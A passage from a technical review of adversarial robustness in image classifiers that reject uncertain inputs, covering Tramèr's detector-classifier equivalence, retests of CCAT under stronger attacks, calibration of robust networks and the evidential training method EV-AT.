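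The first proof also needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. Tramèr gives the adversarial patch as an example that fails this condition. If an attacker may repaint one small square anywhere in an image, two changes in a row can leave two separate squares, which a single patch up to twice the size may not cover. With an adversarial frame of fixed width, repainting the border twice is no more powerful than repainting it once. The recipe then works without halving anything, and a detector robust to frames implies a slow classifier that is equally robust to them. This result is unsurprising, since a classifier can ignore the border.

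*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023), a paper about copying machine-learning models, extends the argument to inputs from outside the training distribution. A detector that robustly recognises such inputs implies a robust classifier if it also has access to the labels, but not if it only checks whether an input is familiar, since that doesn't require distinguishing a 3 from an 8. CCAT's perfect results on attacks that start from noise are therefore compatible with weak robustness around real images.

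### What published detectors were claiming

The theorem lets us check a detector's reported results by asking whether any known classifier is that accurate at half the budget. Tramèr did this for 14 published detectors. Some papers reported only how often the detector rejected clean images and how often it missed attacked ones, so Tramèr added these two rates to the classifier's clean error to get an upper bound on the risk. For one CIFAR-10 detector, rates of 20% and 19% and a clean error of 5% gave a risk of at most 44%, so this amounted to a claim of at least 56% robust accuracy. The sum can count the same image twice, so the actual claim may have been stronger.

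These are some of the comparisons. The last column is the accuracy of the best classifier Tramèr knew of, at half the detector's budget.

| Dataset and norm | Detector's budget | Claimed accuracy with rejection | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 1.7 | 90% | 66% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
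| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| ImageNet, L∞ | 2/255 | 30% | 55% |

The claimed accuracy of the detector in the third row was 75% at an L2 budget of 2.9. If that were true, the recipe would turn the detector into a slow classifier with 75% accuracy at a budget of 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. The claims for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than any then known, usually by a wide margin, and none of the papers mentioned such an advance.

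Either those detectors contained a breakthrough in classification or their evaluations were wrong. Tramèr considers faulty evaluations much more likely. Most of the papers had tested only fixed attacks that ignored the detector, and stronger attacks later broke several of the defences. Many of the detectors were also simple statistical tests on a network's features, and such simple methods have not produced robust classifiers.

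Certified defences avoid the problem of weak attacks because they prove for each image that no allowed perturbation succeeds. Their results agree closely with the factor of two. On CIFAR-10, a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255 and a certified classifier reached 39% at 4/255. With both budgets doubled, the figures were 32% and 33%. Tramèr warns that the comparison means less for certified methods, since unlimited computing time would obviously help to certify a classifier by allowing a check of every point in the ball. The match is still a fair description of what current techniques achieve.

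### Applying the check to CCAT

The same arithmetic applies to CCAT, which was not among the 14. In the table below, the implied accuracy at half the budget is 100% minus the thresholded robust error that Stutz and colleagues reported. The last column gives the nearest classifier result in Tramèr's survey.

| CCAT test | Reported error | Implied accuracy of a slow classifier | Best classifier in the survey |
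|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST, L∞ 0.4 | 11.9% | 88% at 0.2 | 94% at 0.25 |
| MNIST, L2 3 | 0.3% | 99.7% at 1.5 | 72% at 2.1 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.03 | 68.4% | 32% at 0.015 | 79% at 0.016 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.06 | 92.4% | 8% at 0.03 | 59% at 0.039 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 2 | 52.2% | 48% at 1 | about 57% at 1 |

The 57% is an estimate, interpolated linearly between the survey's 66% at 0.85 and 36% at 1.35. MadryLab's *robustness*, a software library from 2019, includes an ordinary adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with a measured accuracy of 52.7% under PGD at an L2 budget of 1. CCAT's result therefore implies only what researchers could already do a year before its publication.

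Today's best classifiers can only have made the 48% figure less remarkable, though a leaderboard does not show by how much. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, found that rankings depend heavily on the budget. When they moved away from the standard L2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 defences shifted by at least five places. The top-ranked classifier may therefore not be the best at a budget of 1.

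Thresholded robust error differs slightly from Tramèr's risk because its denominator leaves out images that have no version above the threshold, and because it doesn't automatically count a rejected clean image as an error. CCAT's clean results limit the size of the difference. CCAT classified 89.9% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, and at least 99% of those pass the threshold, or about 89 in every 100 images. The error among accepted clean images was 6.7%, so about 6.4 wrong answers per 100 images also pass. CCAT therefore rejects about 4.6 clean images in 100, all of which Tramèr's risk counts as errors. Depending on how many of these also have a confident error nearby, Tramèr's risk is between 52% and 57%, and the implied accuracy at a budget of 1 is between 43% and 48%.

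So the CIFAR-10 figure passes the check, even though the L2 attack behind it missed errors that the L∞ attack had found. The check couldn't detect this because a good classifier could plausibly reach 48% accuracy at a budget of 1, although CCAT did not. Passing the check doesn't confirm a claim, since the check only catches claims that are implausibly high.

The MNIST result under L2 looks suspicious. CCAT's clean accuracy was also 99.7%, so the implied classifier would lose almost no accuracy to an attacker with a budget of 1.5. The survey's 72% is for a larger budget, so the two results are only roughly comparable, but this figure needs a retest with other attacks more than any of CCAT's others.

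*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) retested CCAT under L∞ attacks, using stronger searches and Tramèr's definition of risk. On MNIST at 0.4, the risk was 24.5%, about double the error that Stutz and colleagues had reported. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255 (0.063), it was 91.2%, almost the same as the reported error. The large difference was on SVHN, where the reported error was 53.1% at 0.06 and the retested risk was 94.5% at 16/255. The thresholds and budgets differ slightly, but not by enough to explain 41 points. Tramèr's check would also have missed this discrepancy, because the original SVHN figure implies 47% accuracy at 0.03, and TRADES with a confidence threshold reached 53% at about that budget in the new tests.

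### Whether slow classifiers are easier to build

Tramèr's theorems show that a strong detector implies a strong but slow classifier. This is surprising, and so a reason to be sceptical about detectors, only if slow classifiers are about as hard to build as fast ones, which the theorems don't prove. Tramèr admits that nobody knows whether they are, but gives two reasons to think so. For one artificial task, other researchers have proved that more robust classifiers need more data, however much computing power is available. Adversarial training can also reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, so the difficulty seems to be in generalising to new images, which extra computation has not solved.

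Both reasons mainly concern training, whereas the classifier in the first theorem does its extra work after it sees the input. In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) found that this timing can matter. An attacker has to find one perturbation that works, which is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A defender who trains a robust network has to find weights for which every perturbation fails. The paper proves that, even when the network has to be robust on only one input, the defender's problem is complete for $\Sigma_2^P$, a class that most researchers believe to be strictly harder than NP.

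The computational advantage shifts from the attacker to the defender if the defender waits for the input. Marro and Lombardi describe a defence that attacks each input as it arrives, to find the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer. With an exact attack, running this defence is NP-hard, while evading it with a larger perturbation is $\Sigma_2^P$-hard. These are worst-case results about networks that the proofs construct to compute logical formulas, so they don't show that ordinary image classifiers behave this way. The defence also checks only whether the answer is stable, so it can accept a stable answer that is wrong.

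Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss give a stronger theoretical reason in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025, version of October 2026). They prove that a defence which computes after seeing the input can be strictly stronger than every defence that publishes a fixed model. The proof relies on several cryptographic assumptions and comes from their work on generative tasks, where a system produces content instead of choosing a class. The result is consistent with Tramèr's theorems, but it makes his assumption less safe. If computation at the time of use can increase robustness, a detector that implies a slow classifier with record robustness is less implausible than it sounds. Such a detector would still need a convincing evaluation, which most of the 14 detectors lacked.

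### What a factor of two is worth

Supporters of rejection can also accept the equivalence and argue that doubling the budget is a large gain. The MadryLab network with 52.7% accuracy at an L2 budget of 1 has only 18.6% at 2. By the second theorem, a slow detector built from it would have about 52.7% accuracy at 2, nearly three times the network's own.

The drawback is that this detector rejects every clean image that an attack of size 1 could change. The network classifies 81.6% of clean images correctly, and the detector would reject about 35% of those. Stutz and colleagues allow only 1%. An operator who can send a third of all cases to a person could use such a detector, but most operators could not.

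Palumbo and colleagues measured the gain from a practical version, which uses PGD to search near each input for a change in the predicted class. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network had 44.8% robust accuracy without rejection and 63.4% with it. But a later comparison in the same paper gives only 45.8% for what the text describes as the same model with rejection under the same attack. If the lower figure is right, rejection raised robust accuracy by only one percentage point.

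They also use the construction in a setting where the learner sees the unlabelled test images before it answers. In theory, rejection triples the perturbation that the learner can tolerate in this setting, though the procedure is not guaranteed to find a suitable classifier. Their practical method reached 73.9% at 8/255. They applied Tramèr's check to this result, and it passed because the best classifier had 79% at 4/255. The 79% is only the best accuracy known at the time, although they call it a theoretical upper bound.

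Chen and colleagues generalise the second theorem, for two classes, by letting the rejection distance vary, so a detector doesn't have to reject everything within half the budget of a class boundary. Suppose a classifier is robust at three quarters of the budget and rejects only inputs within a quarter of the budget of its boundary. It then labels every perturbation up to half the budget correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels larger ones within the budget. The base classifier has to be more robust than in Tramèr's version, but small changes to an image no longer cause rejections.

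Chen and colleagues also object that Tramèr's risk, like thresholded robust error, gives no penalty for rejecting a barely altered image. If a self-driving car rejects a slightly smudged speed-limit sign, a person may need to take over. In their MNIST test, CCAT rejected at least one version altered by 0.02 or less for 99.3% of images. When they counted those rejections as errors, CCAT's loss at a perturbation budget of 0.4 rose from 24.5% to 99.4%.

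## Whether robust training makes confidence trustworthy

Low confidence is useful only if it marks wrong answers, so a threshold that rejects barely altered images is of little use. Some researchers report that adversarial training makes confidence a better guide to errors, even when nobody designed the training for rejection. The evidence for this depends on how researchers measure confidence and, even more, on which attack they use.

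### Seventy-one robust networks and their ordinary counterparts

Grabinski and colleagues collected 71 adversarially trained networks from the L∞ leaderboard of RobustBench. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they also trained an ordinary network of each architecture for comparison. The ordinary networks used no extra data, even when their robust counterparts did, so a difference within a pair reflects the whole training recipe, not only the use of adversarial examples. They tested all the networks on clean images, under PGD, and under the Square attack, which uses no gradients and makes random changes to an image, within its budget, until the network's answer changes.

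The robust networks were consistently less overconfident than ordinary ones. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks were highly confident in both right and wrong answers, and under PGD attack they were more confident when wrong than when right.

Low confidence on errors is not enough to make a network's confidence trustworthy. Two unusual architectures, one that normalises its internal features and one that combines three networks, had low confidence on their errors with or without adversarial training. But they also had low confidence on their correct answers, so their confidence distinguished correct answers from errors no better than that of other networks.

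AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, measures the separation directly. Grabinski and colleagues give it for a few CIFAR-10 networks:

| Network | Clean | PGD | Square |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PreActResNet-18, ordinary | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| PreActResNet-18, robust | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| WideResNet-28-10, ordinary | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.91 |
| WideResNet-28-10, robust | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

An AUROC of 0.09 means that a wrong answer had higher confidence than a correct one about 91% of the time. Robust training reversed this under PGD, but on clean images the ordinary networks were better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones in both pairs.

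Changes to the architecture helped a little more, adding about 0.02 over the other robust networks. A robust PreActResNet-18 that filters out high frequencies when it shrinks its feature maps reached 0.98 under PGD, as did a robust WideResNet with learnable activation functions. Grabinski and colleagues suggest that such components affect confidence as well as accuracy, but each comparison in the table uses only one or two robust networks.

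### Why calibration error misleads under attack

In the study's CIFAR-10 tests under PGD, calibration error averaged 0.27 for the robust networks and 0.68 for the ordinary ones. This large difference is not necessarily an improvement, because at low accuracy the worse classifier can have the lower calibration error.

Suppose an attack fools one classifier on every image, always with confidence 0.3, so its calibration error is 0.3. A second classifier withstands the attack on half the images, with confidence 0.9 when it is right and 0.7 when it is wrong. The gaps between its confidence and accuracy are 0.1 and 0.7, which average to a calibration error of 0.4. The second classifier has the worse calibration error, although it is right half the time and rejecting predictions with confidence below 0.8 would remove all its errors.

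An inequality that Grabinski and colleagues quote explains the problem. With accuracy $a$, overconfidence $o$ and underconfidence $u$ (the average shortfall from full confidence on correct answers),

$$\big|(1-a)\,o - a\,u\big| \le \mathrm{ECE}$$

As accuracy approaches zero, the calibration error approaches the average confidence of the wrong answers. It then doesn't measure whether correct answers have higher confidence than wrong ones. This happened on CIFAR-100, where ordinary networks got almost everything wrong under PGD but had a slightly lower calibration error than robust networks, 0.22 against 0.23. Grabinski and colleagues call the measure meaningless in that case.

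The CIFAR-10 figures are also odd for clean images, where ordinary networks averaged 0.67, almost the same as under PGD. These networks classify about 95% of clean images correctly, with nearly full confidence in most answers, so the average gap between confidence and accuracy should be around 0.05. The paper's formula raises each gap to a power before averaging. If the power is very large, the result approaches the largest gap at any confidence level, which might explain the 0.67. The comparison between robust and ordinary networks may still be fair, but 0.27 and 0.68 are not reliable measures of the typical gap.

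### What the Square attack tests

Grabinski and colleagues also used confidence to tell correct answers on clean images from errors on attacked ones. Under PGD, this worked well for robust networks and failed completely for ordinary ones. Under the Square attack, it worked little better for robust networks than for ordinary ones, and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 some ordinary networks classified more of the attacked images correctly than robust ones did. Grabinski and colleagues conclude that robust networks overfit the gradient attacks used in training.

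The Square attack and PGD differ in when they stop as well as in whether they use gradients, and either difference could explain the confidence results equally well. The Square attack stops as soon as the answer changes, which leaves the image just past the boundary between two classes. Confidence is low there in almost any classifier, so even an ordinary network can pass this test. PGD keeps raising the loss after the answer has changed, which leads to extreme confidence in an ordinary network. Running a gradient-free attack until it maximised confidence in a wrong class would separate the two explanations.

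The results on naturally degraded images are also mixed. Robust networks were less overconfident than non-robust ones on every type of corruption. On average, their confidence also separated correct from incorrect predictions somewhat better, but it did so worse on images with added fog or altered brightness, contrast or saturation.

In *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) argue that defending a network against adversarial examples also makes its uncertainty estimates more secure. This is plausible, since training that limits how much an attack can change the network's outputs also limits how much it can change the confidence. But confidence can be hard to change without being informative. For example, an attack could not change the confidence of a classifier that reports 0.6 on every input, but that confidence would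 not help identify errors.

### A comparison with matched training

The 71 networks came from many research groups, which trained them in different ways. The July 2026 benchmark by Sournac and colleagues removes most of those differences and compares robust training methods. It covers CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a large and a smaller architecture, and four kinds of data augmentation.

The existing methods include ordinary adversarial training, TRADES, and versions of both with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which also shifts the network's weights in a harmful direction during training. IKL-AT uses an improved version of TRADES's measure of disagreement, and TRADES-EMFF adds outputs based on evidence for each class. The remaining method, evidential adversarial training (EV-AT), was introduced with the benchmark.

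Higher robust accuracy did not reliably bring better selective classification. Averaged over clean images and AutoAttack, IKL-AT had an accuracy of 69.90%, against 68.05% for ordinary adversarial training. But its AUGRC, for which lower is better, was 8.00 against 7.85. (The benchmark multiplies AUGRC by 100.)

The cause of that result is not obvious. Under AutoAttack alone, IKL-AT had the better AUGRC of the two, about 11.8 against 12.5, because it made fewer errors. It did worse on clean images, with 4.2 against 3.2. Sournac and colleagues also say that IKL-AT and TRADES-AWP have weak AUGRC under attack with basic augmentation, but in their results these two have the lowest (best) values of the six existing methods. AUGRC depends on both accuracy and ranking, so AUROC better measures whether the ranking itself got worse. The table averages their CIFAR-10 results for the large network over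 the four augmentations.

| Method | Accuracy, AutoAttack | AUROC, clean | AUROC, AutoAttack | AUROC, PGD-100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Adversarial training | 51.6% | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| Adversarial training + AWP | 52.8% | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| TRADES-AWP | 55.1% | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| IKL-AT | 55.8% | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| EV-AT | 55.9% | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.79 |

Among the four existing methods, the ranking of errors gets steadily worse as robust accuracy rises, both on clean images and under AutoAttack. This is the clearest support for the benchmark's main claim. Under 100-step PGD, however, the four methods score within about 0.02 of one another, and the most robust ranks errors no worse than the least robust.

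PGD-100 fooled fewer images than AutoAttack for every method in the table, but it did far more damage to the confidence ranking. For ordinary adversarial training with basic augmentation, accuracy was 54.4% under PGD-100 and 51.6% under AutoAttack, but AUGRC was worse under PGD-100, at 15.9 compared with 12.3. The earlier comparison, across different networks, could only suggest that AutoAttack understates how badly an attack can degrade a rejection rule. This comparison uses the same networks for both attacks and confirms it.

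This is partly because AutoAttack searches for any error, regardless of the classifier's confidence in it. Its standard software also returns the clean image when all four of its attacks fail, so correct answers keep the high confidence of clean images and are easy to tell from errors. PGD-100 alters every image, so it also lowers confidence in the answers that stay correct. Neither attack tries to maximise confidence in a wrong class, so even PGD-100 may understate the damage.

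A classifier can also have a high AUROC under AutoAttack and still make errors among its most confident predictions. Sournac and colleagues measured the share of inputs each method could accept while keeping the error rate among them at or below 5%. With AugMix augmentation and under AutoAttack, TRADES-AWP could accept 26%, IKL-AT 23% and TRADES-EMFF 18%. A perfect ranking by confidence would have let each accept more than half, so even TRADES-AWP had to withhold about half of its correct answers.

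Under attack, uncertainty still separated correct from incorrect predictions well on average, with an AUROC above 0.9 for all three methods. Sournac and colleagues' conclusion that it no longer separates them is therefore too strong. However, enough errors had very high confidence that meeting a strict risk limit would require rejecting many predictions.

### What a Dirichlet output adds

Softmax produces a single set of class probabilities. An evidential network, such as the one EV-AT trains, produces a distribution over possible sets of probabilities, known as a Dirichlet distribution. For each class $k$ the network outputs an amount of evidence $e_k \ge 0$, from which it computes

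$$\alpha_k = e_k + 1,\qquad S=\sum_k \alpha_k,\qquad \bar p_k=\frac{\alpha_k}{S}$$

The values $\alpha_k$ are the concentrations, $S$ is the total concentration, and $\bar p_k$ is the average probability of class $k$. If there is no evidence for any class, every $\alpha_k$ is 1 and the classes are equally likely.

Suppose the evidence for cat, dog and ship is 8, 1 and 0. The concentrations are then 9, 2 and 1, and the average probabilities are 0.75, 0.17 and 0.08. Concentrations of 90, 20 and 10 give the same averages but a much narrower distribution around them: the standard deviation of the probability of "cat" falls from 0.12 to 0.04. A small total concentration can therefore represent an unfamiliar input, and a large total with evenly divided evidence can represent a familiar but ambiguous one, whereas softmax gives the same output for both.

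This extra information does not by itself stay reliable under attack. Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020) tested four kinds of Dirichlet-based network with ordinary training in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*. They used PGD to change the predicted class, without targeting the uncertainty. The networks were about as certain on the adversarial examples as on the original images, and larger perturbations were still hard to detect. In one example, an image of a frog was classified as a "deer" or a "bird" with a total concentration at least as high as before. Two of the four networks detected a weaker one-step attack better than PGD, so testing with that attack alone would have overstated how well they detect attacks.

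They also measured how well certainty ranked correct answers above wrong ones, using the area under the precision-recall curve. For one evidential network on CIFAR-10, this score fell from 97.9 on clean images to 57.2 at an L2 budget of 0.2 and 10.2 at 0.5. These figures exaggerate the damage to the ranking, because an uninformative ranking scores the percentage of answers that are correct, and that percentage falls under attack. The unchanged certainty on attacked images is stronger evidence that certainty is unreliable under attack.

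The problem also occurred on non-image data. On a table of sensor readings from electric motors, the same score fell from above 99 to between 8 and 23 for all four networks at a budget of 0.1. Attacks on text are different, because the attacker rewrites words and no pixel budget applies. Neither this study nor the two studies of robust image classifiers tested text.

Kopetzki and colleagues then tried adversarial training on these networks. It made the predicted classes more robust, but the published abstract of *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* calls its effect on the models' robustness minor. Smoothing predictions over nearby inputs has not solved the problem either. *Quantifying Adversarial Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning using Conflict Resolution* (2025) reports that a smoothed evidential network remained significantly overconfident under attack.

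*Robust Adversarial Quantification via Conflict-Aware Evidential Deep Learning* (Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou, 2026), the final version of that work, does not change the trained network. Its method transforms each input in several ways that should preserve the label, measures how much the network's outputs disagree, and raises the uncertainty when they do. The need for this repair is further evidence that Dirichlet outputs alone are not enough. The result for TRADES-EMFF, which combines evidential outputs with adversarial training, also supports this. On CIFAR-10 with the large network, it had the worst AUGRC under AutoAttack with two of the four augmentations and the second worst with the other two.

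### How EV-AT trains the evidence

EV-AT differs from these methods in applying adversarial training to the concentrations themselves. Its loss has two terms:

$$L_{\mathrm{EV}}(\alpha,y)\;+\;\beta\,D\big(\log\alpha,\ \log\alpha^{\mathrm{adv}}\big)$$

The first term uses only the clean image. It rewards the network for putting evidence on the true class, and a penalty pushes evidence for the wrong classes towards zero. To compute the penalty, EV-AT resets the true class's concentration to 1 so that correct evidence isn't penalised. In the example with concentrations 9, 2 and 1, the penalty would apply only to the one unit of evidence for "dog".

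Sournac and colleagues describe the part of the loss that rewards fitting the labels in two non-equivalent ways. The formula in their main text averages the true class's probability over the Dirichlet distribution and then takes the logarithm, which simplifies to ordinary cross-entropy, $-\log(\alpha_y/S)$. In the example, this equals 0.288 whether the concentrations are 9, 2 and 1 or ten times as large. Their list of training settings instead gives the expected negative log-likelihood, which takes the logarithm before averaging. This equals 0.302 for the smaller concentrations and 0.289 for the larger ones, so only this version also rewards the network for gathering more evidence, which raises the total concentration.

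For the second term, PGD searches within the budget for the perturbation of each training image that most changes the log-concentrations, as measured by a divergence $D$. Training then reduces that change. Sournac and colleagues call this robust evidence alignment and set its weight $\beta$ to 20.

Logarithms matter because they measure relative change. If the concentrations for "cat" and two other classes are 9, 2 and 1, adding 9 units of evidence for "cat" raises its probability from 0.75 to 0.86. If the concentrations are 90, 20 and 10, the same 9 units raise it only from 0.75 to 0.77. The logarithm of the "cat" concentration rises by 0.69 in the first case and 0.10 in the second.

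Sournac and colleagues prove that if an attack changes no log-concentration by more than $\rho$, it can multiply or divide the total concentration by at most $e^{\rho}$ and each average probability by at most $e^{2\rho}$. With $\rho = 0.1$, a probability of 0.75 cannot fall below 0.61. Limiting the change in the probabilities also limits the change in their entropy, which measures how evenly they are spread. EV-AT rejects inputs whose entropy is above a threshold, so such an attack cannot change whether an input is rejected if its entropy starts far enough from the threshold.

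The bound holds only where training has kept the change in outputs small, and it gives no reason to expect the change to stay small under a larger perturbation budget. It also applies to wrong predictions, so if the network confidently misclassifies a clean image, stable outputs keep it confident in the wrong class when the image is perturbed.

The rejection score is an entropy that depends only on the Dirichlet distribution's average probabilities $\alpha_k/S$, which are exactly the softmax of the log-concentrations. The total concentration $S$ does not directly affect the score, so multiplying all the concentrations by ten leaves it unchanged. Any benefit at the time of use must therefore come from how training changed the probabilities.

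### Which parts of EV-AT matter

Sournac and colleagues removed or replaced one component at a time, using CIFAR-10, the large network and AugMix. The results are averages over clean images and images attacked with AutoAttack.

| Version | Accuracy | AUGRC |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full EV-AT | 71.5% | 6.67 |
| Ordinary cross-entropy as the clean loss | 69.6% | 7.88 |
| No weight perturbation | 68.5% | 8.21 |
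| Alignment of concentrations, no logarithm | 67.3% | 10.26 |
| Alignment of average probabilities | 64.6% | 10.43 |
| Standard KL divergence for alignment | 70.6% | 7.60 |
| Ordinary cross-entropy attack in training | 71.3% | 6.38 |
| No alignment | 20.1% | 37.67 |

The evidential loss and the logarithm both help. Weight perturbation, an existing technique unrelated to evidence, helps about as much as the evidential loss. Without weight perturbation, EV-AT has an AUGRC of 8.21, which is worse than the 7.93 of ordinary adversarial training with the same augmentation.

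EV-AT's special attack on the evidence seems unnecessary, since an ordinary cross-entropy attack gave nearly the same accuracy and a better AUGRC. The improvement comes from how EV-AT uses the attacked images.

The version without alignment is a poor control. It classified only 39% of clean images correctly, while ordinary CIFAR-10 networks reach about 95%. Its training evidently failed, so comparing against it can't show how much alignment adds to a working evidential network.

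The network trained by aligning the average probabilities had 37.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 56.2% for the full method, yet its AUROC under the attack was 0.99, the highest in the set. The images it still classified correctly were presumably those with the highest confidence to begin with. A network can therefore have a near-perfect AUROC under AutoAttack and still be much easier to fool than one with a lower AUROC.

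### How large the improvement is

Averaged over the four augmentations, EV-AT improves on TRADES-AWP, the strongest existing method by this combined measure. Accuracy over clean images and AutoAttack rises from 70.29% to 71.84%, and AUGRC falls from 7.68 to 6.52. About 0.3 points of the 1.16-point fall in AUGRC come from EV-AT making fewer errors, and would remain even if both methods ranked their errors perfectly, while the rest comes from EV-AT ranking its errors better.

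EV-AT is not clearly harder to fool than TRADES-AWP. Its accuracy is 2.3 points higher on clean images but only 0.8 points higher under AutoAttack. That 0.8-point lead comes from AugMix, where the results of TRADES-AWP varied widely between seeds. Over the other three augmentations, the two methods tie at about 56% under AutoAttack. EV-AT therefore shows that confidence can become more trustworthy without a loss of robustness, which existing methods had not achieved.

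The advantage under attack shrinks when the attack damages the ranking more. Sournac and colleagues repeated part of the comparison with PGD-100, using entropy as the rejection score for every method. The figures are AUGRC values.

| Augmentation and images | TRADES-AWP | EV-AT |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cutout, clean | 3.57 | 2.85 |
| Cutout, PGD-100 | 13.41 | 13.14 |
| AugMix, clean | 3.90 | 3.00 |
| AugMix, PGD-100 | 13.28 | 13.16 |

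With Cutout, EV-AT's lead falls from 0.75 under AutoAttack to 0.27 under PGD-100. With AugMix, it falls from 2.27 to 0.12, which is far smaller than TRADES-AWP's standard deviation of 1.90 across seeds. Most of EV-AT's remaining advantage is on clean images.

The rejection score may explain a little of the difference. EV-AT's AUGRC on clean Cutout images is 2.85 with entropy but 2.64 in the main results, while the other methods' figures are the same in both. EV-AT's main results therefore seem to use a different score, although the method is described as using entropy.

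Results on other datasets mostly favour EV-AT. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, EV-AT with Cutout had a lower AUGRC under AutoAttack than IKL-AT (33.2 against 33.9). On CIFAR-100 with basic augmentation, however, IKL-AT was more accurate than EV-AT under PGD-100 (35.2% against 33.5%) and had the lower AUGRC (25.8 against 27.0).

None of these results shows what happens under a larger budget. Sournac and colleagues take EV-AT's lead across a sweep of attack budgets as a sign of robustness beyond the standard setting of 8/255, but 8/255 is the largest budget in the sweep. Their table of training settings doesn't give the training budget. If it was also 8/255, as is usual on CIFAR-10, no attack in the sweep exceeded it.

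There is also no strong reason to expect EV-AT's confidence to fall once an attack exceeds the training budget. The alignment term trains the network to give an attacked image the same output as the clean one, which usually means keeping its confidence high, although Sournac and colleagues illustrate the method with a diagram in which attacked inputs move towards higher entropy. In matching attacked outputs to clean ones, EV-AT resembles TRADES more than CCAT, and TRADES still made many confident errors at twice its training budget.

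## Whether rejection survives attacks designed against it

CCAT, unlike EV-AT, trains a network to give low confidence on attacked images, and in the original tests a confidence threshold then caught many of the errors. Those tests could count only the errors that the attacks found, so a low count might mean that few confident errors existed near the test images, or that CCAT's flat output made them hard to find. Researchers have since attacked CCAT with better searches and proposed other rejection rules meant to hold up better.

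### How a flat output hides errors

Suppose a classifier gives each of ten classes a probability of about 0.1 almost everywhere around an image, except in a small pocket where a wrong class gets 0.9. An attacker who reaches the pocket has found a confident error. In the flat region, however, the logits hardly change with the input, so the gradient is close to zero. PGD in the L∞ norm uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so its steps stay the same size, but tiny, nearly arbitrary differences determine their direction.

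The backtracking attack of Stutz and colleagues has two further weaknesses in such a flat region. First, its step size shrinks whenever a step fails to raise the wrong-class confidence. After about 24 failures in a row, the step is ten times smaller, and the attack may never leave the region. Second, it targets the currently most likely wrong class, which is a nearly arbitrary choice when all nine wrong classes have probabilities near 0.1.

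### CCAT under a better search

Chen and colleagues trained CCAT networks with the original settings and ran two attacks on them. The first was the backtracking attack, with 1,000 iterations and ten random restarts. The second made separate runs towards each of the nine wrong classes, using three step sizes and several starting points, and kept the most confident error. Each of these runs lasted only 200 iterations, but together they took roughly three times as many steps as the backtracking attack.

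Error rates in the table are in per cent. The first column of figures gives the thresholded robust error that Stutz and colleagues reported for the worst of their seven attacks. The other two columns give Tramèr's risk, which also counts rejected clean images as errors.

| Dataset and L∞ budget | Original report | Retest, backtracking | Retest, one run per class |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 7.4 | 11.5 | 16.8 |
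| MNIST, 0.4 | 11.9 | 14.7 | 24.5 |
| SVHN, about 0.03 | 39.1 | 35.9 | 54.7 |
| SVHN, about 0.06 | 53.1 | 37.7 | 90.9 |
| CIFAR-10, about 0.03 | 68.4 | 56.3 | 72.3 |
| CIFAR-10, about 0.06 | 92.4 | 61.8 | 91.2 |

The last two columns describe the same networks with the same thresholds, so the gaps between them can only come from the attack. On SVHN, doubling the budget seems to barely matter under the backtracking attack, but the better search finds confident errors on more than half of the images that had seemed safe. Adding AutoAttack brings the SVHN figure to 94.5%, worse than the 88.2% for ordinary adversarial training with a confidence threshold.

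The retest changes little on CIFAR-10 at the larger budget, because the original evaluation included gradient-free attacks that had already exposed the errors. SVHN was therefore the only colour dataset on which CCAT had seemed robust to a larger L∞ budget, and that result no longer holds.

The MNIST result still holds, though in a weaker form. At a budget of 0.4, ordinary adversarial training and TRADES failed on every image even with a rejection threshold, and AutoAttack found no further errors in CCAT. Chen and colleagues tested only L∞ attacks, so CCAT's large advantages under L2, L1 and L0 attacks have not been tested with the stronger search.

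Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, tested CCAT independently on CIFAR-10, and their results also depend on whether the attack targets each wrong class in turn. They report the share of accepted answers that are correct, with the threshold set to accept 95% of correct answers. Under 100 steps of ordinary PGD at 16/255, twice the training budget, this share was 45.1% for CCAT and 37.6% for TRADES, so CCAT looked better. At 8/255, switching from ordinary PGD to the targeted attack cut the share from 51.7% to 34.2% for CCAT, but only from 57.6% to 53.7% for TRADES. They did not run the targeted attack at 16/255.

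*Using Reed-Muller Codes for Classification with Rejection and Recovery* (2023) still repeats the original claim, describing CCAT, one of its comparison methods, as reliably rejecting perturbed inputs. This claim is no longer tenable for large L∞ perturbations on SVHN and CIFAR-10.

A confidence threshold also does little for networks with ordinary adversarial training. In tests by Chen and colleagues, adding one raised robust accuracy at the training budget from 84.7% to 91.6% on MNIST, from 45.1% to 46.1% on SVHN and from 47.6% to 50.0% on CIFAR-10. At the larger budget, it changed accuracy by no more than 0.3 points on any dataset. The attackers in these tests looked for confident errors, and they found one for nearly every image they could get the network to misclassify.

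### Rectified rejection

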